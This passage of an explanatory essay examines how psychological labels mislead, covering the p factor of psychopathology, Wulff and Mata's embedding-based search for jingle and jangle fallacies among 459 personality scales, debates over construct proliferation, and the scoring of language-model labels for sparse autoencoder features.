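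In a higher-order model, diagnoses load on group factors, which load on p, so p is linked to the diagnoses only through the groups. If depression loads .80 on the internalizing factor, which loads .88 on p, depression's implied loading on p is .80 × .88, or .70. This model is stricter than a bifactor model because the ratio between general and specific loadings must be the same for every diagnosis within a group. In the Swedish table, the ratio is 1.10 for depression and .63 for eating disorder, so no higher-order model could reproduce those loadings exactly. The bifactor model's extra freedom also lets it fit chance patterns in the sample, so a better fit is weak evidence that it is right.

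In *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, Caspi, Houts and colleagues (2023) fitted both models to 12 measures of symptoms in 2,066 British twins aged 18. The symptoms fell into three groups: internalizing, externalizing (such as conduct problems and drug dependence) and thought disorder (such as hearing voices). In the higher-order model, these groups loaded on p at .88, .61 and .79, respectively.

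The two parts of grit had only one correlation between them, which could not determine two loadings. Three groups have three correlations, which are just enough to determine three loadings but not to test them. The higher-order model therefore fitted exactly as well as a model with three correlated groups and no p. Studies with only two groups can't determine the loadings without further assumptions. *Disentangling shared and unique effects of parenting on psychopathology*, a recent study of children's behaviour, gives this limitation as one reason for choosing a bifactor model.

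### How the factor got its name

The name comes from *The p Factor* (2014), by Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues. They used data from the Dunedin Study, which has followed about 1,000 people born in one New Zealand city in the early 1970s. Interviewers had repeatedly asked participants about symptoms of mental disorder over 20 years, from adolescence to midlife. At first, the researchers explained 11 disorders with three factors: internalizing, externalizing and thought disorder.

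These factors were correlated with one another, at roughly .5 to .8. In their later history of the idea, Caspi and colleagues recall that they had rejected a single factor in the 1990s, when they had no good data on psychotic symptoms. This time they tried a higher-order model, but the software couldn't solve it. They turned to a bifactor model after Benjamin Lahey's group published one. They chose the letter p to echo g, the general factor of intelligence, which summarizes the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

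People with higher p scores had more impaired lives, more mental disorder in their families, worse developmental histories and poorer brain function early in life. Caspi, Moffitt and colleagues suggested that p could explain why researchers struggle to find causes, biological markers or treatments specific to one disorder.

The parallel with g and the habit of writing "the p factor" encourage readers to think that different teams have measured one attribute, even though a single letter seems to commit its users to less than a word like "diligence" does. The set of disorders used to derive p has changed even within the Dunedin Study. *Replicability of structural brain alterations associated with general psychopathology* uses 14 disorders (including ADHD, eating disorders and post-traumatic stress) instead of 11, and still calls the result "p".

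### Rival readings of p

Researchers disagree about what a high score on the general factor (p) means. Some interpret it as negative emotionality, a tendency to become distressed easily. Jennifer Tackett, Lahey and colleagues reported in 2013 that some of the same genes influence negative emotionality and the general factor in young people. Charles Carver and colleagues instead proposed that p reflects impulsive responses to emotion, since people who immediately act on every feeling will get into many kinds of trouble. Caspi and Moffitt emphasize disordered thought, and in *All for One and One for All* (2018) they describe p as a scale of severity with thought disorder at its extreme.

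Other interpretations of p don't require a trait. One is impairment, which Smith (2020) discusses separately from the substantive interpretations. Many disorders make it harder to work or keep friends, and symptoms might correlate because they share these consequences. Eiko Fried, Ashley Greene and Nicholas Eaton (2021) treat p as a summary index, the sum of its parts. Such an index can be useful even if its parts have no common cause, just as a household's total debt is useful even when the debts have different causes.

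These interpretations of p would lead to different treatments. If p is impulsive responding, teaching people to pause before they act might protect them against many disorders. If it is impairment, it is at least partly a result of the disorders. If it is only a sum, there may be nothing general to treat.

Southward, Cheavens and Coccaro (2023) point out in *Defining the p-factor* that researchers had mostly inferred such theories from the diagnoses with the highest loadings, although the diagnoses included varied between studies. They tested five theories in one sample of 1,833 adults: negative emotionality, impulsivity, disordered thought, impairment and low cognitive ability. Pettersson counts their study among those that support impulsivity, but also lists it as one of two in which p correlated with negative emotionality at more than .80. A correlation that high makes it hard to reject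 negative emotionality in favour of impulsivity.

### The same symptoms in a different model

The twin data show how much a modelling decision can change which symptoms load most strongly on p. Caspi and colleagues usually kept the specific factors of the bifactor model uncorrelated, but also tried letting them correlate. The table gives the average loading of each group of symptoms on p. For the higher-order model, this is the symptoms' average loading on their group multiplied by the group's loading on p.

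| Symptoms | Higher-order model | Bifactor, specific factors uncorrelated | Bifactor, specific factors correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externalizing | .34 | .34 | .52 |
| Internalizing | .50 | .53 | .35 |
| Thought disorder | .49 | .46 | .29 |

The models were all fitted to the same answers from the same people. The first two give almost the same p, which a reader of those columns might call "distress". The third, which fitted best, gives a p that looks more like a tendency to misbehave.

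People's scores changed much less than the loadings did. Scores from the first two models correlated at .99, and scores from the two bifactor models correlated at .80. The lowest correlation across all the versions of p the researchers tried was .69. *P-Factor(s) for Youth Psychopathology Across Informants and Models in 24 Societies* reports closer agreement, from .973 to .994, between four ways of scoring young people's problems, including a simple total.

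Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because both scores come from the same answers. If a teenager ticks the wrong box, the mistake enters every version of her p score. Caspi and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases with the same sample and content. High correlations between models therefore can't show that p in a Swedish medical register is the same as p in interviews with New Zealanders.

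They also compared how each version of p related to seven outside variables: family history, social class, childhood intelligence, childhood self-control, maltreatment, victimization in adolescence and inflammation. Every version showed much the same pattern, and they took this to mean that p has the same meaning whichever model produces it. But the separate internalizing, externalizing and thought-disorder factors also showed nearly the same pattern, except that externalizing was more strongly linked to poor self-control. The comparison barely distinguishes problems as different as hearing voices and drug dependence, so it is unlikely to detect a change in the meaning of p.

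The names of the specific factors are also ambiguous. Researchers often use "internalizing" both for the ordinary factor behind depression and anxiety and for what remains of it after p is accounted for. In the twins, internalizing symptoms had an average loading of .57 on the ordinary factor but .23 on the remainder, where none of the loadings was statistically significant. Caspi and colleagues recommend calling the remainder "p-free internalizing" so that readers don't apply findings about one to the other.

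### Different samples and symptoms

Researchers have to use loadings to compare p across samples, because no individual has a score in more than one. In *What Is the General Factor of Psychopathology?* (2020), Holly Levin-Aspenson and colleagues compared loadings for 11 diagnoses in two community surveys (8,098 and 19,823 people) and a group of 2,900 psychiatric outpatients. The models generally fitted well, but the interpretation of p varied across samples and methods.

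One of their measures was the congruence coefficient. To calculate it, researchers multiply each loading in one sample by the matching loading in the other, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared loadings. A value above .95 usually counts as high similarity. The coefficient between the two community surveys was above .95, but neither survey matched the outpatient sample as closely. Many loadings in the outpatient sample also fell below .40, the researchers' cutoff for an important diagnosis.

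Two sets of loadings can pass the threshold even when their order differs. Suppose three symptoms have loadings of .5, .6 and .7 in one sample and .7, .6 and .5 in another. The order is reversed, so the ordinary correlation between the two lists is −1, but the congruence coefficient is 1.06 ÷ 1.10, or .96. When all loadings are positive and of similar size, as they tend to be for p, this coefficient can't show whether the same symptoms have the highest loadings in both samples.

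Levin-Aspenson and colleagues therefore also used ordinary correlations, which were moderate and mostly not significant between the surveys and the outpatients. Pettersson objects that with only 11 diagnoses, even a correlation of .48 was not significant. He also notes that 72 per cent of the outpatients had major depression, compared with 18 and 16 per cent in the surveys. When most people have a diagnosis, there is less variation for other diagnoses to correlate with. This is a good explanation of why p looked different among the outpatients, but psychiatrists who want to use p would use it with patients like these.

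Pettersson and his colleagues found much more stability in Sweden. They compared four cohorts of men, each with more than 300,000 members, and the loadings on p correlated at .80 on average between cohorts. The relation between p and intelligence was also almost constant, ranging from −.17 to −.20. However, all four cohorts came from one country and had the same kinds of official records, so there was little that could have changed what p contained.

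Ashley Watts and colleagues took parents' ratings of 2,498 children, removed one scale at a time, and extracted the general factor again after each removal. The new loadings' correlations with the original ones ranged from .01 to .99. Pettersson did the same in ten other datasets, and the loadings changed far less. Average correlations ranged from .77 in the outpatients to 1.00 in one of the Swedish cohorts, although removing one scale from the outpatient data produced a correlation of only .31. Removing one scale doesn't usually change p much, so the children's data look like an exception.

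Removing one scale is a mild test, however, because studies can differ much more than that in the problems they use to extract p. Pettersson describes two successive genetic studies in which Andrew Grotzinger and colleagues extracted a general factor. The first used five diagnoses, which covered only psychotic and internalizing problems. The second used 11 and added externalizing and neurodevelopmental conditions. The first factor could not reflect what internalizing disorders share with ADHD, because the analysis included no disorders like ADHD.

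### Different people doing the rating

In a 2024 review, Watts and colleagues collected 12 studies that used the same family of children's questionnaires. On three scales that should be central to p, loadings ranged from .17 to .87. Across ten studies, the correlation between p and negative emotionality ranged from .13 to .88. They concluded that p replicates poorly and that differences in measurement and samples were not the main reason.

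Pettersson re-examined the studies and disagrees. The eight lowest loadings all came from one Dutch project, and six of those were based on teachers' ratings of six-year-olds. The two highest correlations with negative emotionality came from studies in which the same person rated psychopathology and negative emotionality at the same time. Of the five lowest correlations, two came from studies that measured them years apart, one compared a mother's ratings with a father's, one had been adjusted for other personality traits, and one may be a misprint.

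His explanation of the spread is convincing, but it doesn't make "p" a safer name. If a teacher's ratings produce a different factor from a parent's, a reader needs to know whose ratings were used. *Branched-chain amino acids linked to depression in young adults* calculated p from seven sets of ratings of the same young people, by different raters and at different ages, and the scores correlated at only .10 to .53. Some of that disagreement must come from real change and from teachers and parents seeing children in different places.

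Pettersson tested whether a general factor still appears when raters see the same behaviour. He used data from an older study in which five to eight judges watched each of 940 adults for one to three days. He averaged the judges' ratings and extracted the dimension that explained the most variance. "Anxious" loaded on it at .76 and "social poise" at −.80, and he considers it akin to a general factor. But a general factor of mental disorder should cover rule-breaking as well as anxiety, and this dimension is narrower. Although "hostile" loaded at .51, "rebellious" (−.02), "cannot wait for reward" (−.10) and "stretches limits" (−.13) hardly loaded at all.

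### Why different leading symptoms can give similar scores

Both sides of this dispute can be right about their numbers. A p score is roughly a weighted sum of a person's symptoms. In the earlier example of three symptoms with reversed loadings, if each pair of symptoms correlates at .30, scores computed with weights of .5, .6 and .7 will correlate at .98 with scores computed with weights of .7, .6 and .5. People with severe symptoms of all three kinds score high with either set of weights, and people with none score low. The weights matter mainly for people with an uneven pattern of symptoms. A person who is two standard deviations above average on the first symptom and average on the others would score 1.0 with the first set of weights and 1.4 with the second.

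Pettersson shows the same thing in real data. In records on 909,699 Swedish adults, depression had the highest loading on p (.79) and eating disorders the lowest (.47). He then forced the loadings into reverse order, so that eating disorders had .79 and depression .47. The new scores still correlated with the old ones at .93. Across eight samples and two kinds of model, the correlation averaged .87, with a low of .64.

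He offers this as a defence of p, and it shows that the ranking of people is fairly robust. But it also makes p harder to name. If researchers can reverse the order of the symptoms and keep most of the ranking of people, the symptoms at the top are weak evidence of what that ranking measures. The theories that Southward and colleagues list were based mostly on those top symptoms. A recent study of flourishing and depression, *Accommodating flourishing and depressive symptoms into the bifactor (S–1) model*, found strongly correlated general factors in two models and cautiously called this "structural convergence rather than construct equivalence", a description that also fits p.

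### Is p more than a count of symptoms?

Fried, Greene and Eaton used data from two waves of a large American survey to argue that the general factor is an example of the jangle fallacy. The factor correlated with a count of diagnoses at .99 in the first wave and .87 in the second. They concluded that researchers might as well use the count, which requires no assumptions about an unobserved cause.

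Pettersson replies that a high correlation between a factor and a sum of its indicators is what psychologists normally call good reliability. A thermometer that closely follows the temperature doesn't make temperature redundant. He also argues that the correlation was too high because the model did not allow the count to correlate with the specific factors. In Swedish data on nine diagnoses, the correlation was .74 with the same restriction and .57 without it.

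The lower figure is also a problem for defenders of p. At .57, the count and the factor share only about a third of their variance, so studies that use a total score in place of p may be measuring something else. Pettersson himself uses the total from a children's questionnaire as a proxy for p when he argues that different raters agree about it. In the twin data, p accounted for about 65 per cent of the variance in a total score, a correlation of about .81, which lies between the extremes.

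The choice also depends on what the score is for. Forbes, Levin-Aspenson, Watts and colleagues compared several models to a single factor and to a count of diagnoses in 43,093 American adults, 34,653 of whom took part again later. They found that representing the data well required narrower factors for fear, distress and externalizing. A doctor who only wants to know how badly someone is doing may find the count sufficient, while a researcher looking for the causes of alcoholism will want the narrower factors.

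### Where the dispute stands

Genetic evidence on whether p is a real common cause can depend on how p is modeled. In a study of 11 disorders, Grotzinger and colleagues found 66 genetic variants associated with p when they used a bifactor model, but only 2 when they used a higher-order model. They concluded that a single dimension of genetic risk was of little use. A reader told only that "p has been linked to 66 variants" would not know that a different p, from the same disorders, had been linked to 2.

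Pettersson argues that the test Grotzinger and colleagues used was biased. It compared a model in which a variant acts only through p with a more complex one, and rejected p whenever the complex model fitted better. But a variant could affect both p and one of the specific factors. When he simulated such variants, the test wrongly rejected p about 98 per cent of the time. A method that estimated both effects together detected the link with p about 93 per cent of the time. The simulation shows that the test could have missed real effects, but not that those effects exist.

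Pettersson also concedes that a general factor can appear in data that no general cause produced. Depression might lead people to drink, for example, and drinking might make them lose their jobs and deepen the depression. If disorders reinforced each other in this way, the general factor should grow stronger over time. A meta-analysis of 65 longitudinal studies found that it stayed the same from childhood to adolescence. He treats this as evidence against the idea but not as proof. He tentatively modifies Carver's suggestion, proposing that disorders may share a difficulty in adjusting self-control to the situation, so that too much control is a problem as well as too little.

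There is a stronger case for using p scores than for any of these interpretations of them. In Swedish studies, p predicted later suicidal thoughts, criminal convictions and overdoses beyond what the specific factors predicted, even when different people supplied the earlier and later information. But these results don't establish which interpretation is right, because a score can predict an overdose whether it reflects a trait, the damage done by illness or a sum of separate troubles.

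Caspi and colleagues now think comparing more statistical models won't reveal what p means, and they call for new measures and better-planned comparisons with outside variables. Treatment trials could also help. If p is impulsive responding, a course that teaches people to pause before acting on a feeling should reduce depression, drug misuse and disordered thought together, with the largest improvement in people whose impulsiveness fell most. If p is only a sum, successful treatment for depression should lower the score by roughly the amount depression contributed to it.

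## Both errors counted across 459 personality scales

Researchers questioned the names "grit", "self-control" and "p" one at a time, using separate data for each. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, searched a whole collection of scales, the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a free public set of 4,452 questionnaire items that make up 459 scales. Those scales form 105,111 pairs, and giving both scales in every pair to enough people would be an enormous undertaking. Wulff and Mata instead used a language model to measure how similar the items were in each pair and how similar the labels were, then looked for pairs where the two measures disagreed.

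### How the comparison works

Wulff and Mata took a small public model, MPNet, and trained it further on 200,000 pairs of personality items from questionnaires that large samples had answered. The resulting model represents the meaning of any text as a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding.

They embedded all 4,452 items and averaged the items in each scale to get one embedding per scale. Then they embedded the labels. The IPIP has 254 of these, but 24 name several constructs at once, such as "risk-taking/sensation-seeking/thrill-seeking". Splitting them up gave 277 single labels. Finally, they compared every scale with every other scale, and every label with every other label, using cosine similarity:

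cosine similarity = sum of the products of matching numbers ÷ (length of list 1 × length of list 2)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A similarity of 1 means two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of 768. One "orderliness" scale has two items, at (1.0, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4), which average to (0.9, 0.3). Another "orderliness" scale has items at (0.1, 0.4) and (−0.1, 0.6), which average to (0, 0.5). The similarity between the scales is (0.9 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5), or about .32, while the similarity between their labels is 1. This pair is a candidate jingle fallacy because the scales have the same name but dissimilar contents. A candidate jangle fallacy has similar contents but dissimilar names.

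Single words are hard to embed well. "Warmth" and "organization", for example, have everyday meanings unrelated to personality. Wulff and Mata therefore also tried definitions from the American Psychological Association's dictionary, which covered only 135 of the 277 labels, and definitions written by GPT-4. The GPT-4 definitions matched the scales about as well as the bare labels, so Wulff and Mata kept the labels and avoided the risk of invented content in the definitions.

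### How well the embeddings predict people's answers

If similar wording reflects similar psychology, people should answer similarly worded items in similar ways. Wulff and Mata tested this on five personality questionnaires, each answered by between 15,017 and 546,403 people in the United States. They also tested whether the embeddings could predict each scale's internal consistency, which is how closely answers to its items agree. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual values.

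| What the embeddings predict | Items the model had seen in training | Items it had not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of correlations between items | .96 | .64 |
| Strength of correlations between scales | .92 | .63 |
| Internal consistency of scales | .75 | .61 |

The last column is the fairer test, because the model had already learned from people's answers to the items in the middle column. A correlation of .63 is impressive for a method that uses only the questions, but it accounts for just 40 per cent of the differences in how strongly scales correlate. For unseen items, the predicted correlation between two scales was wrong by .12 to .14 on average, so a pair predicted to correlate at .70 could easily turn out to correlate at .57 or .83. Lawson and Robins's rough guide would suggest that the two scales are siblings at .57 but twins at .83.

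The predictions also leave out direction. Wulff and Mata compared them with the size of each correlation and ignored its sign, so "I am calm" and "I am anxious" can count as closely related.

The test of the labels was weaker. On average, a scale's embedding was more than two standard deviations closer to its own label than to the other labels. This shows that the labels generally suit their scales, but not that readers would confuse two labels the model rates as similar, and a jingle fallacy depends on that confusion.

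### Where the cutoffs come from

Wulff and Mata had to decide how similar two scales must be to count as the same. They based their cutoffs on guesses about how many constructs the 459 scales really measure. They took five as the lowest plausible number, to match the Big Five. If the scales were spread evenly over five constructs, about one pair in five would measure the same construct, so they treated the least similar 80 per cent of pairs as different.

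They took 100 as the highest plausible number of constructs, well below 277, because critics have long complained that psychology has too many. With 100 equally common constructs, one pair of scales in 100 would measure the same construct, so they treated only the most similar 1 per cent of pairs as doing so.

| | Different | Undecided | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scales | below .37 | .37 to .64 | above .64 |
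| Two labels | below .25 | .25 to .50 | above .50 |

A pair is a candidate jingle if the labels count as the same and the scales as different, and a candidate jangle if the reverse holds. Pairs in the undecided range count as neither.

The assumption that constructs are equally common affects the share of pairs that match. If half of the scales measured one construct and the rest were divided evenly among four others, about 31 per cent of pairs would match instead of 20. A more basic problem is that the cutoffs are percentages of the pairs in the collection. Even if psychologists had removed every redundant scale beforehand, the most similar 1 per cent of the remaining pairs would still count as "the same". Wulff and Mata call their criterion "arbitrary but principled" and report that other cutoffs change the number of fallacies but leave the ratio of jingles to jangles much the same.

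### What the search found

Wulff and Mata found 340 candidate jingles and 164 candidate jangles. In one of the jingles, two inventories each have a scale called "orderliness", but the scales have a similarity of only .30. One is about cleanliness, with items such as "leave a mess in my room", and the other is about tradition, with items such as "dislike routine". In another, the labels "friendliness" and "amiability" have a similarity of .66, but the scales' similarity is again only .30. One is about often being in a bad mood, and the other is about warming up quickly to others, which a grumpy person may still do.

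In one jangle, a "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale from different inventories share seven items, including "follow a schedule". Shared items are common in the IPIP, and the two scales in a candidate jangle have 3.8 items in common on average. Pairs with shared items are the most certain jangles, since a sentence doesn't measure something different when it appears under another heading, but a simple count of shared items would also find them. The embeddings are more useful for the seven candidates with no items in common. Wulff and Mata also describe a pair with little overlap, a "happiness" scale and a "forcefulness" scale whose items are both about how confident people feel about themselves.

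By definition, 1 per cent of the 105,111 pairs of scales, or about 1,051, count as having the same content. If labels had nothing to do with content, roughly 80 per cent of those pairs, or about 840, would have had clearly different labels, but only 164 did. Psychologists therefore label personality scales much better than chance, although about one in six pairs with nearly the same content still have clearly different labels.

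### Checking the count

Most of the 340 jingles don't fit the usual definition, which requires a shared label. Only 20 pairs (5.9 per cent) involve scales for the same construct in different inventories. The other 320 have similar labels, such as "organization" and "orderliness". Counting only pairs with a shared label would change the ratio of jingles to jangles from about two to one to about one to eight.

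Counting near-synonyms is defensible, because a reader may well assume that "friendliness" and "amiability" scales are interchangeable. But the different words give some warning, and nobody has tested how often people make this mistake. "Organization" appears in more candidate jingles than any other label (35 of the 340), and it is one of the two words Wulff and Mata had used to illustrate the problem of everyday meanings. Some of those pairs may reflect how the model represents the word more than what the scales measure.

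Jingle fallacies seem fairly uncommon among scales with identical labels. Because 459 scales share 254 labels, at least 205 pairs must have identical labels, and the method flagged at most about one in ten of them. But the IPIP is probably tidier than psychology in general, because its creators adapted scale labels and combined overlapping ones. BPS's *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes* reports that 15 different tests in the American Psychological Association's database are called a "job satisfaction scale" and may cover different aspects of it.

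Some of the jangles are doubtful too. "Neuroticism" appears in 40 of them and "emotional stability" in 23. Psychologists already use these names for opposite ends of one dimension, and the comparison ignores direction, so any pair that matches a neuroticism scale with an emotional stability scale is a false alarm.

The totals in the published article are also inconsistent, without explanation. The 340 jingles and 164 jangles add up to 504, but Wulff and Mata later compare their improved labels with "540 fallacies" under the original ones. Their claim to have removed 58 per cent of the fallacies fits a starting total of 540, whereas 504 would give 55 per cent. The percentages for the jangles don't match the count of 164. If the 40 pairs involving neuroticism are 38.4 per cent of the jangles, there are only about 104.

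The data on shared items suggest that 104 is a slip. Seven candidate jangles share no items and 75 share between one and three. With only 104 jangles in total, the other 22 would have to average at least 7.7 shared items to bring the overall average up to 3.8. The most that the two scales in a candidate jangle could share is 9.7 items on average. With 164 jangles, the remaining 82 would need to average only about five to seven. On the broad definition, jingles outnumber jangles whichever total is right, but any more exact ratio is unreliable.

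### The trade-off between jingles and jangles

Wulff and Mata then tried to give the scales better names and found that removing one error tends to create the other. For example, suppose three scales measure tidying, planning and meeting deadlines. Planning has a similarity of .70 to each of the other two, which have a similarity of only .30 to each other. If a psychologist calls all three "orderliness", tidying and meeting deadlines form a jingle. If she calls the tidying scale "orderliness" and the other two "punctuality", tidying and planning form a jangle. Three unrelated names would produce two jangles. She can avoid both errors only by choosing related names that aren't synonyms, so that each pair of labels falls in the undecided range.

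To relabel the real scales, Wulff and Mata grouped them by the similarity of their content, trying every number of groups from one to 277. For each number, they used a matching procedure to assign the existing labels that fit the groups best overall, then counted the fallacies again. The table shows two results from one of the five grouping methods they used.

| | Labels | Jingles | Jangles | Total |
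|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IPIP labels | 254 | 340 | 164 | 504 |
| 150 groups | 150 | 136 | 18 | 154 |
| 68 groups | 68 | 215 | 13 | 228 |

The solution with 150 groups has the fewest fallacies. Wulff and Mata prefer the one with 68 as a compromise, because it uses less than half as many labels and adds "only a few dozen" fallacies. Going from 150 labels to 68 removes five jangles but creates 79 jingles, almost one for each label saved. The net increase is 74 fallacies, or nearly 50%. A teacher who wants a manageable overview of personality might accept that, but 150 labels would be safer for a meta-analyst who uses scale names to decide which studies to pool.

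The original labels do worse than either solution on both errors, so psychologists could improve them without trading jingles for jangles. But the improvement in the table is partly a result of the method, which used the same embeddings to group the scales, choose their labels and evaluate the result. With 68 groups, 375 of the 459 scales have one of the five labels closest to their content, compared with 244 under the original labels, but the matching procedure was designed to maximise this closeness. Researchers could test the new groups independently by checking whether scales in the same group correlate highly in real respondents and predict the same outcomes. Wulff and Mata suggest a related test, in which researchers build new scales from individual items and check how well they predict real-world outcomes.

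### Similar wording and similar psychology

Some critics doubt that comparing wording can show what scales measure. *What are we really measuring?* discusses a questionnaire meant to measure how much people avoid their own unpleasant thoughts and feelings. Its items include "I'm afraid of my feelings", which suits the label well. Yet scores correlate strongly with other self-reports of distress and only modestly with behavioural measures of avoidance. People who are miserable may agree with the items whether or not they avoid anything. Comparing embeddings of the label and the items would show that they match, but not that the scale may be measuring distress instead of avoidance.

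The same article argues that if a model with no feelings can predict how people's answers go together, the answers may partly reflect the wording of the questions. In that case the correlation of .63 would show that embeddings and questionnaires share a bias, and wouldn't validate either of them. The article cites Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, for the principle that measurement requires a traceable link between the attribute and the number, which no pattern among the numbers can supply. (The article's author is also promoting a rival framework for measurement, whose validation study is still under way.)

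This objection is partly right, but people have to understand a question to answer it, so a good questionnaire should produce some agreement between meanings and answers. Someone who is tidy will agree both that she keeps her desk neat and that she puts things away. Researchers can't tell from correlations between answers whether such agreement comes from tidiness or from a bias in wording. They need outside evidence, such as a photograph of the desk, including when they use factor analysis.

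Embeddings are also of little use for measures that have no items. The worst jingle among the earlier cases, between self-control questionnaires and the Stroop task, could not have appeared in this search because the Stroop score comes from response times. In their later article, Wulff and Mata acknowledge that most work with embeddings covers text-based measures, which are only a small part of psychological measurement.

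A different objection is that rival vocabularies can be useful. A clinician and a personnel manager may want to divide the same behaviour differently because they make different decisions. Wulff and Mata accept this and present their method as an aid to debate. They say that experts should agree on the smallest and largest number of constructs a field needs, and that language models can't be neutral judges because they reflect the biases of their training data. *Beyond redundancy* similarly treats the results as hypotheses about which constructs are alike. This is the right way to use the 504 candidates. A psychologist who can test only 20 pairs of scales on real people would do much better to choose them from that list than at random.

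### Calls for fewer constructs

Many psychologists want to prevent the problem by slowing the introduction of new names. In *A Fragmented Field*, Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) combined two large American Psychological Association databases covering 30 years of research and found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures every year. The field is becoming more fragmented and shows no sign of settling on a standard set.

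Bowling, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *Read my lips*, call for a temporary halt to new constructs in industrial and organizational psychology, the study of people at work. They say the number of constructs in the field has more than doubled since 2013. They blame this partly on incentives, since an article that introduces a construct can attract thousands of citations, and partly on uncorrected measurement error, which can make a new construct look distinct from an old one. Definitions do little to prevent redundant constructs, because researchers can word them to make almost any two constructs sound different.

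Their main example is aggression at work. Until the late 1990s, researchers mostly studied "interpersonal conflict". Within about ten years they had added "incivility", "abusive supervision", "social undermining" and "ostracism". Questionnaires for all four include items about social isolation. Bullying, incivility and interpersonal conflict also have similar correlations with job satisfaction and health. Yet Bowling and colleagues admit that researchers learned something from the new names. The term "abusive supervision" led researchers to ask whether aggression by a boss affects people differently than aggression by colleagues, and "ostracism" drew attention to people who harm others by ignoring them.

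They would lift the halt once journals had adopted stricter standards. Anyone proposing a construct would have to compare it with all its plausible rivals, measure people at least twice, correct fully for measurement error and repeat the result in several datasets. Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues argue instead, in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, that a growing variety of measures is a natural part of science and helps theories develop. They warn that restricting it might hold psychology back. Both sides can cite the history of conscientiousness. As Bowling and colleagues recount, psychologists spent decades proposing traits such as "dependability", "prudence" and "will to achieve" before combining them under that one name. The surplus helped them find the broader trait, but only because someone eventually merged the narrower ones.

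### The neglected error

Lorne Hartman responds in *Beyond redundancy* that this campaign addresses only one of the two errors. A halt to new names would prevent jangles, but many existing broad names cover several different things. "Organizational justice", for instance, can mean that pay is fair, that the procedure for setting it is fair, that managers are polite, or that they explain their decisions honestly. These don't always occur together, since a rude manager who explains nothing might still pay an employee well. "Organizational commitment" covers people who stay in a job because they love it, because they feel they ought to, or because they can't afford to leave. In one meta-analysis, the first two kinds of commitment correlated at about .63, but the third was much more weakly related to both. Researchers have given the three kinds separate names, so they can avoid a jingle by reporting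 a score for each instead of a single score for "commitment".

A search for jangles can create a jingle if it leads someone to merge terms for different things. In *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, Güss and Powell (2026) used a language model to compare different writers' definitions of paired terms from theories about two kinds of thinking, and concluded that the terms describe very similar things. One pair was the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 1" and "System 2", for fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Another was the philosopher Immanuel Kant's distinction between knowledge that depends on experience, which they placed alongside System 1, and knowledge that doesn't, which they placed alongside System 2. But Kant's distinction has nothing to do with speed or effort. A chemist who spends three years establishing a compound's melting point gains knowledge from experience,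 and does so slowly and deliberately.

Wulff and Mata's count doesn't establish that jingles are more common than jangles, because the answer depends on how near-synonyms are treated. Their relabelling better supports Hartman's concern, since cutting the number of labels from 150 to 68 made jingles more common while hardly reducing jangles. A ban on new names could have a similar effect if researchers had to publish a genuinely new measure under an old name. Journals could guard against this by extending Bowling and colleagues' standards to old names, so that anyone who calls a new scale "job satisfaction" has to show that it agrees with the existing scales of that name.

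## One label shared by 101 language-model features

Psychologists named the 459 scales that Wulff and Mata searched, but language models name most SAE features. Researchers then test whether each name predicts where its feature is active. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) argues that a name can pass this test and still fit many other features.

### From activating texts to a label

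Automated interpretability began with neurons, the individual units of a network. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a free pipeline that does the same for SAE features in three steps.

They first recorded where each feature was active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In one large dictionary, about 15 per cent of the features were never active, so the sample contained no examples from which to describe them.

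For each remaining feature, they showed a second language model 40 short passages in which the feature was active, with the active tokens highlighted, and asked what the passages had in common. The passages for one feature included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The model's description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing a million features this way at $200.

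If the model is given only the passages where a feature is strongest, it tends to write a short, specific label that misses weaker uses, like "court rulings" for feature D in the first section. If the passages cover the full range of strengths, the label can become too broad to mean much. A broad label is also more likely to fit other features.

### Scoring a label on new text

In the third step, a language model uses only the label to predict where the feature is active in new passages. The table shows invented results of this step for the two candidate labels for feature D.

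| New passage | Is D active? | Prediction from "court rulings" | Prediction from "an authority announces a decision" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge refused bail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tribunal upheld the fine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The umpire called the batter out | Yes | No | Yes |
| The council rejected the plan | Yes | No | Yes |
| The minister announced her engagement | No | No | Yes |
| She photographed the old courthouse | No | No | No |
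| Simmer the sauce for an hour | No | No | No |
| The train left at noon | No | No | No |

A common score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of active passages and the share of inactive passages that the model gets right. "Court rulings" scores (2/4 + 4/4) ÷ 2 = .75. The broader label scores (4/4 + 3/4) ÷ 2 = .875, despite the mistake about the engagement. Guessing would give about .50.

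Researchers call this method detection. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Bills and colleagues used simulation, in which the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) credits detection and freely available models with cutting the cost about 150-fold. But scores from different teams are hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in running the pipeline.

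A good score may also have little to do with the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results for 500 random GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and their labels. The site cuts passages where a feature is active to 17 tokens centered on its strongest activation, so the ninth token is nearly always marked. In inactive passages, it almost never is. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without reading the label, gives a balanced accuracy of .979, compared with .838 for language models that read the labels.

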